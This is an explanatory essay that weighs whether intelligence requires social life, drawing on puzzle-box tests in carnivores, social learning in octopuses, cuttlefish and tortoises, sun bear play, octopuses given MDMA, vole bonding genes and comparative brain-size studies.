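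Between 2007 and 2009, a team led by the zoologist Sarah Benson-Amram took puzzle boxes to nine North American zoos. Each box was a steel-mesh cage with a hinged door and a simple bolt. Inside, where the animal could see and smell it, was its favourite food, which could be anything from bamboo to dead baby goats depending on the animal. To get it, the animal had to slide the bolt sideways or turn the box until the bolt fell open. The box was about 64 cm long for most of the larger species and half that size for the smaller ones. Scientific American's *Animals with big brains are better at problem solving* reports that each animal had 30 minutes to open the box.

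The team tested 140 animals from 39 species, and 49 of them opened the box. In the table, a relative brain size above zero means a family has larger brains than body size would predict.

| Family | Species | Animals tested | Animals that opened the box | Relative brain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears | 5 | 13 | 9 (69%) | 0.20 |
| Raccoons and relatives | 3 | 13 | 7 (54%) | 0.08 |
| Weasels, otters and relatives | 4 | 17 | 8 (47%) | −0.01 |
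| Cats | 13 | 52 | 15 (29%) | −0.09 |
| Hyenas | 2 | 7 | 2 (29%) | −0.19 |
| Red panda | 1 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 0.19 |
| Civets and relatives | 2 | 4 | 1 (25%) | −0.15 |
| Dogs and relatives | 7 | 25 | 6 (24%) | 0.19 |
| Mongooses | 2 | 5 | 0 | −0.42 |

Bears did best and mongooses worst, the opposite of what we would expect if group life made animals better at solving problems in general. However, these families differ in many ways besides their social lives, and the samples are small. Even if one mongoose in three could open the box, all five in a sample would fail about 13 per cent of the time.

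The team used a statistical model to separate the possible causes. It estimated how an animal's chance of opening the box changed with brain volume, body mass and group size, and also with the animal's dexterity, how soon it approached the box, how long it worked and how many different things it tried. Because the model estimated all these effects together, the team could compare species with larger and smaller brains at the same body mass. The team also accounted for repeated trials with the same animal and for kinship between species, so 13 kinds of cat did not count as 13 separate pieces of evidence.

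Each estimate from the model has a range of plausible values. A positive estimate means success becomes more likely as the factor increases. If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

Species with larger brains for their body size were better at opening the box (the estimate for brain volume was 8.5, with a range from 1.3 to 16.3). This result held when the team left out species with fewer than three animals, and when they left out those with fewer than four. It became slightly weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, when they counted only each animal's first three trials. Brain size also leaves much unexplained. The dog family has almost the same relative brain size as the bears, but far fewer of its members opened the box.

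The estimate for group size was −0.04, with a range from −0.3 to 0.2. The team concluded that their results do not support the social brain hypothesis. The data show no sign that living in groups helps, but they do not rule out a large effect. If the estimate describes the change for each extra group member, an animal from a species that lives in groups of 11 would have about seven times a solitary animal's odds of success at the upper end of the range, and about a twentieth of those odds at the lower end.

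The researchers also compared solitary with social species, regardless of group size, and reported no difference. This comparison adds almost nothing, because the range around its estimate, about −110,000 to 110,000, was so wide that the model could not estimate the difference.

These results also depend on a single mechanical task. More dexterous animals tended to do better, though the difference was not statistically clear, and another kind of problem might have favoured other families. The box did test more than strength or luck, since heavier species did worse at a given brain size, and animals that opened it got faster with practice, so they had learned something about how it worked.

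### Lions and hyenas against leopards and tigers

Borrego and Gaines (2016), in *Social carnivores outperform asocial carnivores on an innovative problem*, came to the opposite conclusion. They gave a puzzle box to two social species, lions and spotted hyenas, and two solitary ones, leopards and tigers. The social species solved it more often, which Borrego and Gaines took as evidence that the demands of group life improve thinking in general, including about problems that don't involve companions.

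Lions had already done well on another puzzle, which Goldman describes in *Lions are the Brainiest of the Big Cats*. Borrego's team hung up a box of raw beef that a lion could open by pulling a rope. Of 12 captive lions, seven solved it on their own and four more after watching another lion. Ten of these 11 remembered the solution five to seven months later.

Lions, leopards and tigers are closely related, so a difference between them is less likely to come from body shape or distant ancestry than a difference between a bear and a mongoose. But the lion is the only social species of the three, so anything else that sets lions apart could also explain a difference in their performance. Borrego acknowledged that habitat and diet might play a part. Spotted hyenas are a second social species, but they belong to another family and differ from tigers in many ways. In the zoo experiment, hyenas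 and cats had the same success rate, although only seven hyenas took part.

Both teams can therefore be right about the animals they tested. Lions and spotted hyenas may be better at such puzzles than leopards and tigers, even if group life makes little difference across carnivores. The sample of 39 species represents the whole order better than the sample of four, but it included so few animals of each species that it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for social species.

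### Persistence, fear and captivity

Group life might also affect how long an animal tries rather than how well it thinks. Borrego and Gaines found that the social species spent more time on the puzzle and that persistent individuals were more successful. Benson-Amram's team included working time as a separate factor in their main model. If social animals succeed because they try for longer, the benefit would appear in that model as an effect of working time, and the estimated effect of group size would be small.

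The zoo data provide some evidence for this. Working time had a positive estimate, and the effect became statistically clear when the team limited the analysis to species with at least three animals. But when the team left working time out of the models, group size improved their fit only slightly. Persistence can therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, but probably not all of it.

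Later work supports the connection between group life and persistence. O'Connor (2024), in *Exploring Innovation and Behavioral Flexibility in Captive Carnivores*, studied 80 animals of 17 species. One of her tests used a multi-access box, which has several solutions and so tests whether an animal can hold back one response and find another. Social species were more persistent with the box. Species with larger brains for their bodies differed in persistence and in how long they took to succeed. These results fit both 2016 studies, in which Borrego and Gaines connected social life with persistence and Benson-Amram's team connected brain size with solving the problem.

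Persistence does not always help, however. In Kenya, researchers gave a steel box of raw meat to 62 wild spotted hyenas, and only nine opened it. Live Science's *Captive Hyenas Beat Wild Peers in Puzzle Solving* reports that the successful hyenas tried a wider range of actions than the others, such as biting, flipping and pushing the box, but those that simply kept going had no advantage.

Fear of new objects could also make a species look less intelligent than it is. O'Connor and Vonk (2022), in *Scaredy-cats don't succeed*, asked zookeepers to rate 52 cats of 13 species on traits such as calmness, curiosity and caution, and gave the cats a multi-access box. Cats rated as cautious, or as fearful and aggressive, were less likely to open it. The ratings are subjective, and keepers at different zoos rated different animals. But the result resembles the one from Naples, where octopuses that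 were less attracted to new things were less likely to get the crab.

If leopards and tigers are warier of strange objects than lions, they could fail more often without being any worse at solving problems. O'Connor and Vonk's sample can't test whether social cats are bolder, because 11 of the 13 species live alone. In the 39-species experiment, animals that approached the box sooner did not clearly do better, so fear is unlikely to explain every difference between species.

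Captivity complicates all these comparisons. Captive hyenas did much better with the steel box than the wild hyenas in Kenya, and captive animals tend to be more comfortable with objects made by people. Zoo results may therefore overstate how well a species would do in the wild. They could also rank species wrongly if life in a zoo makes some species bolder than others. O'Connor found that animals born in the wild behaved differently from animals born in captivity, and in her 2022 sample with Vonk, six of the seven pumas were born in the wild but none of the seven lions were.

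*In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) recommends comparing animals that people have raised in similar ways, and adds that researchers have rarely managed to do this. It also warns that a species may fail a test because it lacks the senses, body or motivation for it, rather than the intelligence. Successes are therefore more informative than failures. When nine bears open a box, we know that bears can do it, but five failures by mongooses could have several explanations.

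### What the carnivore tests mean for the evolutionary version

Solitary species did not generally fail these tests, so the results do not support the broad evolutionary version of the convergence claim. Bears did better than any other family in the zoo experiment, and solitary animals succeeded in several other experiments. Borrego and Gaines may be right that group life gives carnivores an advantage, but a solitary species can solve a problem even if a social species does better.

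A defender of the claim could reasonably object that opening a box is too simple to count as high intelligence. Sliding a bolt takes one step, and an animal can find the solution by chance. The octopus puzzle was more demanding because the researchers changed it repeatedly, but trial and error could still explain the last stage. None of these tests requires anything close to human ability, so they are evidence against the claim only at the levels of intelligence that animals reach.

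The box and cuttlefish experiments all tested practical skills with food as the reward, so they do not contradict Kershenbaum's narrower claim about human-like intelligence or the idea that group life improves social skills in particular. Holekamp and Benson-Amram (2017), in *The evolution of intelligence in mammalian carnivores*, still considered it unclear which challenges in an animal's environment favour better thinking, or how general intelligence evolves alongside more specialised abilities.

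Bears and raccoons did well with the box and mostly live alone as adults, so they would be the most useful for narrowing this down, but they are also among the animals researchers know least about. Lea and Osthaus report that the literature on dogs is larger than that on all other carnivores combined. They found substantial recent research on some aspects of thinking in some bears, but the work they cite on raccoons is older.

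The northern raccoon also behaves flexibly outside the laboratory. O'Connor notes that its population is growing and that it lives at higher densities in cities than in the countryside, where food and shelter are different. Its close relative the pygmy raccoon has probably declined by more than 80 per cent since 2000 as people changed its habitat. The two species may differ in flexibility, but they also live in very different places, and we cannot tell from population counts which difference explains these trends. A fairer test would give the same problem to both species and to close relatives that live in groups, and would need many more animals than the 13 members of the raccoon family in the zoo experiment.

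## Experiments on social learning and social motives in solitary animals

Puzzle-box experiments show that some solitary animals are clever, but they don't explain why those animals live alone. An octopus may be unable to learn from other octopuses or respond to what they do. It may be able to do both but have no desire for company. Or it may have a social motive that stays dormant in its usual circumstances.

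A solitary animal that can learn from its neighbours but still avoids them is a better counterexample to the convergence claim than one that cannot understand them. A defender of the claim could say that an animal that cannot understand others lacks the kind of intelligence that leads to social values. The better counterexample would be weakened if the animal that avoids its neighbours had a dormant social motive, but that motive would support the claim only if intelligence had produced it.

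### Octopuses that watched other octopuses

Octopuses have little opportunity in the wild to learn by watching one another, but Fiorito and Scotto (1992) reported in *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris* that common octopuses can do it. They trained 27 octopuses as demonstrators, 18 to choose a red ball over a white one and nine to choose the white ball. The correct ball had a piece of fish attached to the back, and the wrong one gave a 12-volt shock. All 27 chose correctly in the last ten of their 40 training trials.

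Untrained octopuses then watched from an adjacent tank as a demonstrator made its choice four times, according to India Environment Portal's *Not just any old mollusc*. When the researchers gave these observers a pair of balls, most immediately chose the same colour as their demonstrator. They learned faster than the demonstrators had, and they still did well five days later.

Three objections weaken this result. One is that octopuses tend to prefer red balls. In *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses*, Boal (1996) notes that untrained octopuses in the same study chose red 53 per cent of the time on the first day and 78 per cent on the fifth, without any reward. An observer that chose red after watching a demonstrator do so might therefore have come to choose it anyway. The observers that chose white are better evidence because they went against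 this preference.

Critics in *Science* also argued that the observers might have learned less than it seemed. Seeing another animal handle an object can draw an observer's attention to it, an effect called stimulus enhancement. The observer then goes to the same object without having learned that it provides food. In *Stimulus Enhancement*, Heyes, Ray and colleagues (2000) tested rats with two levers, one of which another rat had pressed 100 times for food. Rats that had been able to see this favoured the same lever, even though both now gave food. An octopus whose attention had been drawn to the white ball would choose it too.

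The last objection is that the octopuses may have responded to unintended cues from the experimenters, who held the balls by hand in view of the animals. In an earlier experiment, Boal stayed behind barriers until the octopus made its choice, and none of the four octopuses learned which of two shells brought a reward. However, they belonged to a different species, and the shells may have been harder to tell apart than the balls. Boal's review found that experiments with hand-held, moving objects were slightly less successful than others, and concluded that researchers' hopes had not systematically inflated the results.

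Dawes and colleagues repeated the ball experiment in 1993 with almost the same procedure and got consistent results, but published only an abstract. There is therefore fairly good evidence that an octopus can be influenced by what it sees another octopus do. It is much less clear that the observer understands what the other octopus is doing.

### Cuttlefish and the smell of crab

An experiment with cuttlefish shows how easily an animal can appear to learn by watching. Inexperienced cuttlefish often attack a crab from the front and get pinched. With practice, they learn to attack from above or behind. *Observational learning does not explain improvement in predation tactics by cuttlefish* (Boal, Wittenberg and Hanlon, 2000) tested whether cuttlefish need less of this practice if they can watch others. The researchers raised cuttlefish from eggs, kept them away from crabs for about four months,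 and divided them into four groups.

| Cuttlefish in the group | Experience before their first attack | Result of the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | Often pinched |
| 12 | Watched seven attacks by experienced cuttlefish | Mostly avoided pinches |
| 12 | Saw crabs with well-fed cuttlefish that did not attack | Mostly avoided pinches |
| 6 | Smelled crabs seven times without seeing them | Mostly avoided pinches |

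Cuttlefish that had only smelled crabs did about as well as those that had watched others hunt. The smell may have made them hungrier and more attentive. If the researchers had tested only the first two groups, they would probably have concluded that cuttlefish learn to hunt by watching. All three prepared groups did about as well on their first attack as the unprepared group did on its second, but none matched the technique that the unprepared group had developed by its fifth.

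Cuttlefish may still learn from each other in some situations. In a later experiment, newly hatched cuttlefish learned to hold back an attack in fewer trials after watching another hatchling receive the same training. The two tasks were very different, and cuttlefish may be able to learn from others what to avoid but not how to catch a crab.

### Tortoises that went around the fence

Red-footed tortoises receive no parental care. In *Social learning in a non-social reptile (Geochelone carbonaria)*, Wilkinson, Kuenstner and colleagues (2010) placed food behind a fence that the tortoises had to walk around. Some tortoises first watched a trained tortoise do this, and others had no demonstrator.

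AnimalWise's *Social Learning in Tortoises* (2012) reports that the tortoises without a demonstrator went up to the fence near the food but never found the way around it. Every tortoise that watched a demonstrator succeeded at least twice, and two succeeded on their first attempt. So the observers learned something from another tortoise that the first group had not worked out alone.

*Llamas use social information from conspecifics and humans* reports that the tortoises, like dogs, did not go around the same side as the demonstrator, although goats in a similar test did. This makes it unlikely that the tortoises were just following a scent trail. *Cold-blooded culture?* (2025), a review of learning in reptiles, concludes that they learned a general solution rather than a particular route, though how they did so remains unclear. The review also describes bearded dragons, which are mostly solitary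 lizards, learning to open a sliding door after watching another lizard. The researchers compared them with lizards that saw the door open while another lizard sat nearby and did nothing. This is a better comparison than having no demonstrator because it shows whether the other lizard's actions mattered or only its presence.

### Social learning as ordinary learning

Biologists have often assumed that learning from others evolved as an adaptation to group life, which would make solitary species poor at it. Science News' *Tortoise see, tortoise do* reports Wilkinson's alternative proposal that any good learner, social or not, may use a neighbour as a source of clues. Louis Lefebvre, an animal behaviourist at McGill University, expressed the same idea in McGill University's *Science Magazine* (2010): "Information in the environment is information in the environment".

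On this view, a tortoise that sees another tortoise reach food learns from it much as it would from any other useful event. The view also fits a pattern reported in Scientific American's *Cold-Blooded Cognition*: species that do better on social tasks also do better on non-social ones. This pattern has made comparisons between species hard to interpret, since a social species may learn well from others simply because it learns well in general.

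Llamas, which live in groups, got around an obstacle faster and more often after a demonstration by either another llama or a person. This further suggests that an animal that can learn from a different species does not need a special ability to learn from its own.

This explanation has limits. *A Comparison of Individual Learning and Social Learning in Zebrafish* points out that, in the standard theory of learning by association, an animal learns a new action by performing it, so learning one purely by watching would require something more. The tortoise experiment does not show whether solitary animals can do this, because the tortoises already knew how to walk and only had to learn where to go. Group life may also improve social learning without being necessary for it. Bennett Galef, who studies animal behaviour, suggested to Science News that social and solitary species may learn from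 others in different ways. To find out, researchers would need to test tortoises alongside a closely related species that lives in groups.

If the general view is right, a solitary animal can learn from its neighbours without wanting them around. This counts against the idea that an intelligent being will become attached to others because it can learn from them. However, a being that needed far more knowledge than a tortoise does would have a stronger practical reason to stay close to others.

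### Sun bears at play

Learning from a neighbour takes little interaction, but play requires two animals to respond to each other. Sun bears are a useful case because wild adults rarely interact outside mating, even where their home ranges overlap. Taylor, Hartmann and colleagues (*Facial Complexity in Sun Bears*, 2019) filmed 22 unrelated sun bears at a conservation centre in Malaysia. The bears were 2 to 12 years old and lived in groups of up to six, in forest enclosures large enough for them to avoid one another.

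The researchers recorded 372 bouts of play and 931 open-mouth faces. There were two kinds of face, one in which the bear wrinkled its muzzle and showed its upper front teeth, and one in which it did neither. Bears made these faces much more often when their playmate was facing them, although they faced each other for only about 15 per cent of their playing time.

To test for mimicry, the researchers recorded what a bear did within a second of its playmate making an open-mouth face. They compared this with moments when the same two bears were facing each other and playing just as roughly, but the playmate's mouth was closed. Bears were much more likely to open their mouths after seeing an open mouth. They also tended to match the type of face they saw, doing so in 72 per cent of responses to the face with the upper teeth hidden and 82 per cent of responses to the face with them showing.

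At the time, researchers had found such exact matching only in humans and gorillas, both of which live in groups. *Towards the complexity of laugh communication in great apes* (2026) has since reported it in chimpanzees and orangutans. Taylor and colleagues argue that a demanding social environment cannot explain the ability in sun bears, because they live mostly alone. This argument may be too strong, because sun bear mothers often raise two cubs at a time, so a cub may spend its early months with both a mother and a playmate. The ability could have evolved for family life and persisted into adulthood. Its purpose is also unknown, as bears that mimicked more did not play for longer.

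The bears' willingness to play is better evidence about their motives than their mimicry is. They had room to keep apart, and play brought them no food, yet unrelated bears played together repeatedly. This suggests that sun bears have some desire for company that they have little chance to act on in the wild. However, many of these bears were young, and living in groups at the centre may have created the habit. Captivity can change social behaviour in other ways too, since some animals that are solitary in the wild start to form dominance hierarchies when people keep them together.

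Sun bears are therefore a weaker counterexample to the convergence claim than their solitary lives suggest. As in other mammals, any social motive they have may come from being raised by a mother.

### Octopuses on MDMA

Such an upbringing could not explain a dormant social motive in octopuses. *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus* (Edsinger and Dölen, 2018) looked for one using MDMA (ecstasy). In humans, MDMA increases empathy, partly by causing nerve cells to release serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the nervous systems of both octopuses and humans.

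The researchers tested California two-spot octopuses (*Octopus bimaculoides*) in a tank with three connected chambers. One side chamber held another octopus in a perforated plastic container, and the other held an object, such as a Star Wars figure, in a container. The test octopus started in the middle chamber and could move freely. The researchers measured its interest in the other octopus by how long it spent in each chamber.

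In an initial experiment without MDMA, five octopuses met a female in one trial and a male in another, and were more interested in the female. In the main experiment, four octopuses had one trial with a male before receiving MDMA and another with the same male afterwards. They absorbed the drug from seawater, at a dose low enough to avoid the signs of distress that higher doses had caused in preliminary tests. After the drug, they spent more time in the male's chamber and touched his container with the undersides of their bodies and arms.

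Edsinger and Dölen also compared the genes for the serotonin transporter, a protein that MDMA acts on, and found that the part that binds the drug is very similar in octopuses and humans. They suggested that octopuses have the neural machinery for social behaviour but suppress it except during mating, when they have to tolerate each other for a while.

Four animals is a very small sample. If the drug had no effect and each octopus was equally likely to spend more or less time with the male in its second trial, all four would still spend more time with him in one of every 16 such experiments.

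The design has more serious problems. In a commentary, Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) point out that no octopus in the main experiment received a placebo between its two trials, so the animals might have changed their behaviour in the second trial even without the drug. Three of the four had already taken part in the first experiment, where they met several times with octopuses that could not leave their containers, and they might have learned that these octopuses posed no threat. The octopuses being tested might also have become used to the male on the first day and found him interesting again on the next.

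The commentary also reported that each of the three octopuses had spent exactly the same number of seconds in each chamber in two trials that the paper treated as independent. When asked, Edsinger and Dölen confirmed that they had used the same trial both in the first experiment and as the baseline for the second, which the paper had not mentioned.

Touching the container is not clearly social either, because octopuses also explore objects with several arms and the undersides of their bodies when they forage, play or solve problems. Researchers who study MDMA in rats have a more specific measure, the time two rats spend lying side by side. *MDMA (3,4-Methylenedioxymethamphetamine) Analogues as Tools to Characterize MDMA-Like Effects* reports that the drug increases this behaviour, and increases it more in warm surroundings, so the rats are not just huddling against the cold.

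Even a flawless experiment with the same result would leave several explanations open. Serotonin's effects vary across species and do not always make animals friendlier. *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior* reports that injecting serotonin can renew a crayfish's willingness to fight a slightly larger, dominant rival. MDMA might make an octopus less afraid of its neighbour. Since octopuses are curious, it might then investigate the other octopus as it would a jar, without wanting its company.

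A better test would remove the other octopus before measuring the effect. In the version used with mice, a mouse spends time with companions in one setting and alone in another, then chooses between the two settings with no other mouse present. If it prefers the setting where it had company, it probably found the company rewarding. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in Drug-Induced Reward* describes a 2013 study in which Dölen and colleagues found that this preference depends on serotonin and the hormone oxytocin acting together in a part of the brain involved in reward. If an undrugged octopus chose a place because it had met another octopus there, that would be much stronger evidence of a social motive than a drugged octopus touching a container.

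If the MDMA result is sound, it suggests that octopuses have inherited chemical mechanisms that can affect how they respond to each other but have little effect outside mating. It would not show that octopuses value company. It would also barely support the convergence claim, since the drug would have changed their behaviour without making them more intelligent.

### Voles that bond and voles that don't

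Octopuses and humans are very distant relatives. Prairie voles and meadow voles, small North American rodents of the same genus, allow a much closer comparison. Prairie voles form lasting pairs that share a nest and raise their young together. Meadow voles mate with several partners and do not form pairs. They mostly live apart during the breeding season, though they huddle together in winter.

Researchers measure attachment in voles with a partner preference test. A vole first lives with a mate, typically for about a day. The researchers then tether the mate in one chamber and an unfamiliar vole of the same sex as the mate in another, and let the test animal move freely between them for several hours. Prairie voles usually spend much more time huddling with their mate, but meadow voles usually show no preference. The test approximates an experiment that field observers cannot do, because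 the stranger also offers warmth and a chance to mate. A vole that stays with its partner must therefore be responding to something about that particular animal.

Both species produce the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, but their brains respond to them differently. A nerve cell can respond to these hormones only if it has the right receptors. Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens and more vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum, two areas that help make experiences rewarding. The usual explanation is that mating releases the hormones, which in a prairie vole act on these areas and make the partner itself rewarding.

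Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004) tested part of this explanation in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species by manipulating the expression of a single gene*. They used a virus to carry the vasopressin receptor gene into the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles, which increased receptor levels there. After living with a female, the treated males showed a much stronger preference for her than untreated males did.

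Meadow voles already had vasopressin, a reward system and the ability to tell one vole from another. The gene led to attachment by adding receptors that changed how these worked together. The experiment measured a preference in a laboratory, not whether the males would stay with a female in the wild or help to raise her young, so it does not show that the gene gave them all the social behavior of prairie voles.

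A later result complicates the explanation. Drugs that block oxytocin receptors had prevented prairie voles from forming partner preferences, so researchers expected the receptor to be essential. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed prairie voles without the receptor. These voles still preferred their mates to strangers, and the females gave birth and cared for their young.

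One possible explanation is that voles born without the receptor develop another way to bond, while an adult's brain has no time to adapt to a drug. The blocking drugs may also affect other receptors. Berendzen and colleagues did not remove the vasopressin receptor, so their result does not contradict the gene transfer experiment. It does show that no single mechanism controls attachment in prairie voles, which probably depends on several systems that can partly replace one another.

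The comparison between prairie and meadow voles therefore suggests that social motives depend on particular parts of the brain that evolution can strengthen or weaken fairly quickly. This counts against the idea that social motives come with intelligence, though the evidence would be weaker if prairie voles were also much cleverer than meadow voles.

Researchers have measured some cognitive differences between the two species, but not enough to rule this out. In *Sexual selection for spatial-learning ability*, Gaulin and FitzGerald (1989) tested both species in mazes. Male meadow voles did better than females, while male and female prairie voles did about equally well. They linked this to range size, because male meadow voles travel more widely than females and male prairie voles do not. Mazes test only one kind of learning, so this result is weak evidence about which species is more intelligent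 overall. A comparison of general intelligence would need a wider set of problems, including ones that change after the animal has solved them, like the octopus puzzle.

The gene transfer experiment largely avoids this difficulty because it compares meadow voles with other meadow voles. There is no reason to think the treated males were cleverer than the untreated ones, and the treatment targeted a small brain area involved in reward. But Lim and colleagues set out to measure attachment, not intelligence. Giving both groups the same unfamiliar problems would show whether the treatment changed their problem-solving ability as well as their interest in a partner.

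## Brain size compared across solitary and social species

Researchers have tested only a small number of species on puzzles or social learning, but they can compare brain size across far more because they can estimate a mammal's brain size from an empty skull. If high intelligence arises only in lineages that live in groups, as the evolutionary version of the convergence claim holds, large brains should be rare among solitary animals, and the more social species in a group of relatives should tend to have larger brains. Primates fit this prediction to some extent, but carnivores, reptiles and cephalopods mostly do not.

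### How a comparative study works

In a comparative study, researchers look for traits that vary together across species. To measure a mammal's brain, they commonly fill the skull with small beads and measure the volume of the beads. To measure a single region, such as the neocortex, they have to slice a preserved brain or make a virtual cast, so they have these figures for fewer species. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) had whole-brain volumes for 83 primate species but neocortex volumes for only 52.

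Large animals tend to have large brains whether or not they are clever, so researchers usually correct for body size. One way is to fit an equation like this:

log(brain volume) = a + b × log(body mass) + c × sociality + error

The number b describes how brain size increases with body size. Chambers and colleagues estimated it at about 0.55 for primates, after allowing for several other traits. At that value, a species with twice the body mass of another would have a brain about 46 per cent larger. The number c is positive if more social species have larger brains than less social species of the same body mass. Chambers and colleagues measured sociality both by typical group size and by a score from 1 for mostly solitary species to 4 for species that always live in groups.

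Correcting brain size for body size can mislead, because body size evolves too. Suppose a carnivore species shrinks from 20 kg to 10 kg and its brain stays the same. Chambers and colleagues' estimate for carnivores implies that an animal half as heavy should have a brain about a third smaller, so the species' brain would now be about 50 per cent larger than expected. This may happen in practice, since Chambers and colleagues cite evidence that changes in carnivores' brain size lag behind changes in their body size.

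Some researchers therefore prefer absolute brain size, which predicted self-control well in the 36-species experiment with the transparent cylinder. But in the zoo puzzle-box experiment, brain size relative to body size predicted success. A study's result can depend on which measure the researchers choose.

Researchers comparing species also have to correct for shared ancestry. If 20 large-brained solitary species all descended from one ancestor, and 20 small-brained social species from another, then counting them as 40 separate cases would look like overwhelming evidence that solitary life goes with large brains. But brain size and social life may each have changed only once, in which case the 40 species provide only one instance of the two traits changing together.

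To account for shared ancestry, researchers add an evolutionary tree to the model. Species that share more of their history are then expected to deviate from the general trend in more similar ways. A number called λ (lambda) sets the strength of this expectation. At 0, ancestry makes no difference, and at 1, related species are as similar as they would be if the trait had drifted at random along the branches of the tree. For whole primate brains, Chambers and colleagues estimated λ at 1, so ignoring ancestry would have been a serious mistake. The correction stops researchers from overcounting their evidence, but it cannot add independent cases beyond those that evolution produced.

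Even a well-corrected correlation between brain size and group living does not show whether one causes the other. Group life may favour larger brains, or animals with larger brains may be better able to live in groups. A rich food supply might also support both large brains and large groups, even if neither affects the other.

### Company and diet in primates

The social brain hypothesis has its best support in primates. Besides Dunbar's link between group size and the neocortex, researchers have found that primates in larger-brained species deceive each other more and have larger grooming cliques, which are groups that clean each other's fur.

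DeCasien and colleagues challenged the social brain hypothesis in 2017, when they found that diet predicted primate brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eating species tended to have larger brains. Fruit provides more energy than leaves, and an animal that lives on it has to remember where to find it. Shultz and Dunbar objected that the diet data behind this result disagreed with other published data and that the diet categories were defined inconsistently.

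Shultz and Dunbar also asked why such studies reach different conclusions. They collected 44 published analyses of primate brains and combined their p-values, giving more weight to analyses with more species. Sociality was associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet and the pace of life were associated with brain size relative to the body. If they are right, studies that favor sociality and studies that favor diet can both be correct for the measure they use.

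However, a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no link, and is a poor measure of how strong the link is. The 44 analyses are also unlikely to be independent. Researchers have brain measurements for only a fraction of the 250 or so primate species, so many of the analyses probably share data.

Chambers and colleagues compared social and ecological explanations using the same species. They scored each model on its fit, with a penalty for every added variable. Lower scores are better, and they treated a gap of more than 6 points as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model.

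| Variables in the model, besides body mass | Score for primates (83 species) | Score for carnivores (85 species) |
|---|---|---|
| Best social model | −184.2 | −137.4 |
| Best ecological model | −190.8 | −138.8 |
| Best model overall | −208.5 | −141.0 |

For primates, the best model overall included group size, the number of food types a species eats, and three measures of how slowly it develops and ages. Doubling the group size was associated with a brain about 3 per cent larger. In a nearly equivalent model, each one-point increase on the four-point social score was associated with about the same increase in brain size as one more type of food.

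Group life had a small but detectable link with brain size. The evidence for including it in the model was also weak, because a model with diet and pace of life but no social variable scored within 2 points of the best model, which is too close to prefer either.

Shultz and Dunbar expect social effects to be clearest in the neocortex, but neither social measure appeared in Chambers and colleagues' best neocortex model, which contained diet, home range, lifespan and weaning age. The two teams may have reached different answers partly because researchers correct the size of a brain region in different ways. Chambers and colleagues measured region size against the rest of the brain, and they note that using body mass instead can change the results.

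Group life probably contributed to large brains in primates, but these studies do not show that it was the main cause. Primates are also a poor group for testing whether large brains can evolve without group life. According to Shultz and Dunbar, stable groups are more common among primate species than in any other order of mammals, which leaves few solitary primates to compare.

### Carnivores, reptiles and other vertebrates

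Carnivores include many more solitary species, and Chambers and colleagues found no support for the social brain hypothesis in them. Their best model of whole-brain size included only body mass and fertility, with larger brains in species that have fewer young per year. Ecology explained whole-brain size little better than sociality did. The clearest ecological result was that species that range more widely had a larger cerebellum, a region involved in movement and spatial memory, but cerebellum data were available for only 38 carnivores.

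Finarelli and Flynn reached a similar conclusion in 2009 using fossils, which show how brain size changed over time. According to Basava and colleagues' summary of the study, sociality was not associated with increases in relative brain size across carnivores as a whole, and the dog family alone probably explained the link that earlier researchers had reported.

Chambers and colleagues add that bears and musteloids, the group that includes weasels and raccoons, show increases in relative brain size similar to those of dogs. If group life were the general cause of such increases, it should be common in these animals too, but most of them live alone. Bears and musteloids also did well with the zoo puzzle boxes, which is some evidence that their brains affect what they can do.

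The carnivore results are weaker evidence against the social brain hypothesis than they may seem, because few carnivores live in groups. If group life favoured large brains in only a few lineages, a statistical model could easily miss the effect.

Basava and colleagues also review studies of other vertebrates, which have measured social life in quite different ways.

| Animals | What researchers compared | Species with the larger brains |
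|---|---|---|
| Birds | Group size | Those in groups of 5 to 30, compared with solitary species and large flocks |
| Whales and dolphins | Group size | Those in middle-sized groups |
| Bats | Females' mating habits | Those whose females mate with one male |
| African cichlid fish | Care of the young | Those whose females care for young alone (difference found only in females) |
| Reptiles, excluding birds | Solitary or social life | Solitary species |

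The results for birds and whales suggest that the number of companions matters less than how an animal interacts with them. In a group of 20, each animal can have a history with every other, which is impossible in a flock of thousands. Supporters of the social brain hypothesis have therefore put more weight on the quality of relationships. This refinement is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If researchers can choose between group size, pair bonds and parental care after seeing the data, they will often find one that fits.

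Reptiles are the clearest exception in the table. They do not support the main alternative explanation either, since reptiles in more complex habitats did not have larger brains. The larger brains of solitary reptiles count against a general link between social living and brain size. But a reptile can have a larger brain than its social relatives without being very intelligent, so this result does not add an example of an intelligent solitary animal.

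A wider review by Speechley and colleagues in 2024 was more favourable to the hypothesis. It pooled many studies and found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition. The relationship held between species, between members of the same species, and between animals that grew up in different social conditions. It was about as strong in other animals as in primates. But Basava and colleagues point out that most of the studies concerned mammals and birds, and that insects were the only invertebrates. The review therefore supports a link between social life and cognition in the animals researchers usually study, but cannot show whether the link holds in lineages as different as cephalopods.

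### Crowded and isolated fish

Comparisons within one species avoid many of the problems of comparing lions with bears. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compares two populations of a small cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika that shelters in empty snail shells. In one, shells cover the lake bed, and a fish had on average about six neighbours within 50 centimetres. In the other, 14 kilometres away, the shells lie more than ten metres apart on sand, and most of the fish filmed had only a mate nearby.

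The crowded fish interacted with others of their species 0.83 times a minute, compared with 0.12 times for the isolated fish, but the two groups fed at about the same rate. Ma and colleagues then measured the brains of 19 other fish from the crowded population and 24 from the isolated one. At the average body weight, the crowded fish had brains about 17 per cent larger. The difference was especially large in the telencephalon, a region involved in social decisions.

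The 43 fish are a reasonable sample, but they come from only two populations, so any other difference between the shell beds and the open sand could also explain the larger brains. Fish brains can also change considerably during life, so the crowded fish may have grown larger brains in response to their surroundings rather than evolved them.

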